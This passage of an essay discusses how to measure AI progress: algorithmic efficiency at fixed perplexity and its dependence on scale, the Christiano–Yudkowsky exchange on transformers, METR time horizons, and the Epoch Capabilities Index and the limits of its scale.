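"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimated that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Halving every 8 months means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year. The ends of the interval give factors of 5.3 and 1.8, a large difference over a decade. The paper also found that, in recent years, increases in compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had.

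In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined where these savings came from. They estimated that the earlier work implied a 22,000-fold total saving between 2012 and 2023. When they trained small models with and without the period's main innovations, those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Their survey of other published innovations accounted for less than another tenfold gain, which left most of the total unexplained.

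Their explanation is that some innovations reduce the compute needed by a larger factor as models get larger. The older work assumes that this factor is the same at every scale. For example, suppose an old and a new method have the same reducible loss at some small starting scale, and let C be compute as a multiple of that scale. If the old method's reducible loss falls in proportion to C^−0.10 and the new one's in proportion to C^−0.12, the old method needs C^1.2 to match the new one at C. The new method therefore saves a factor of 10 at 100,000 times the starting scale and a factor of 100 at 10 billion times.

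Gundlach and colleagues found that the compute saved by switching from LSTM networks to transformers depends on scale. Including this effect, they could account for a 6,930-fold saving, most of it from the switch. For small models, algorithms had improved much more slowly than the earlier estimate suggested. A claim such as "compute requirements halve every 8 months" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the scale. Their total rests partly on extrapolation from small experiments, a weakness shared by most work on scaling.

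This bears on an exchange that Christiano and colleagues had about transformers in 2021. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever new idea helped more than spending four times as much on compute, and more surprised if it happened in later years. He then looked at the original transformer paper and found that transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of perhaps 100 for translation into German and 10 for French, which he accepted as evidence against his view. Yudkowsky guessed that the older networks would have stopped improving or failed altogether if someone had tried to scale them up to the size of GPT-1. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support a milder version of his guess, in which the older networks keep improving but fall further behind transformers.

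Perplexity also fails to capture some kinds of progress. The data pruning by Ankner and colleagues raised task scores, but a study that tracks compute at fixed perplexity would count it as a step backwards. Such a study would also miss nearly all the gains from post-training, including those in reasoning models.

### Time horizons and combined indices

Forecasters have since moved to measures based on what models do. The best known comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to models. For each model they fitted a curve of the form

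probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The constant h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The trend has since become steeper. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

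The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses the problem Christiano raised of combining many tasks into one measure. Epoch collects scores on dozens of benchmarks and fits a capability for each model and a difficulty and steepness for each benchmark, so that a model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch can therefore compare old and new models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. GPT-4 is at about 126 on this scale and GPT-5 is at 150. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Epoch AI gave OpenAI's newest released model a score of 167.

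Both measures are closer than perplexity to what people want from a model, and both can register gains from post-training, but neither has a natural unit. Epoch could stretch or shift its scale without changing any prediction about test scores, so a gap of 17 points has no meaning apart from the models and benchmarks that define it. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Stretching the lower part of the scale and compressing the upper part would keep the models in the same order but make progress look steady. That scale would be a strange choice, but Yudkowsky had worried about this kind of freedom when Christiano measured progress in Go.

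Time horizons depend on which tasks METR picked and which people it timed, even though hours look like a more natural unit. A model's horizon for programming may be very different from its horizon for running a business. The horizon also gets shorter if the user needs the model to succeed 80% of the time instead of half. No one knows whether going from one hour to two is as big an advance as going from one week to two. A longer task may need only more of the same work, or it may need a plan that still works after a month of unexpected events.

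The METR trend doesn't provide the thresholds either. A forecaster can extend it to a horizon of a month, which is easier to picture than a loss of 1.8 nats, but they would still have to test models on hacking to answer Gwern's question about hacking computers.
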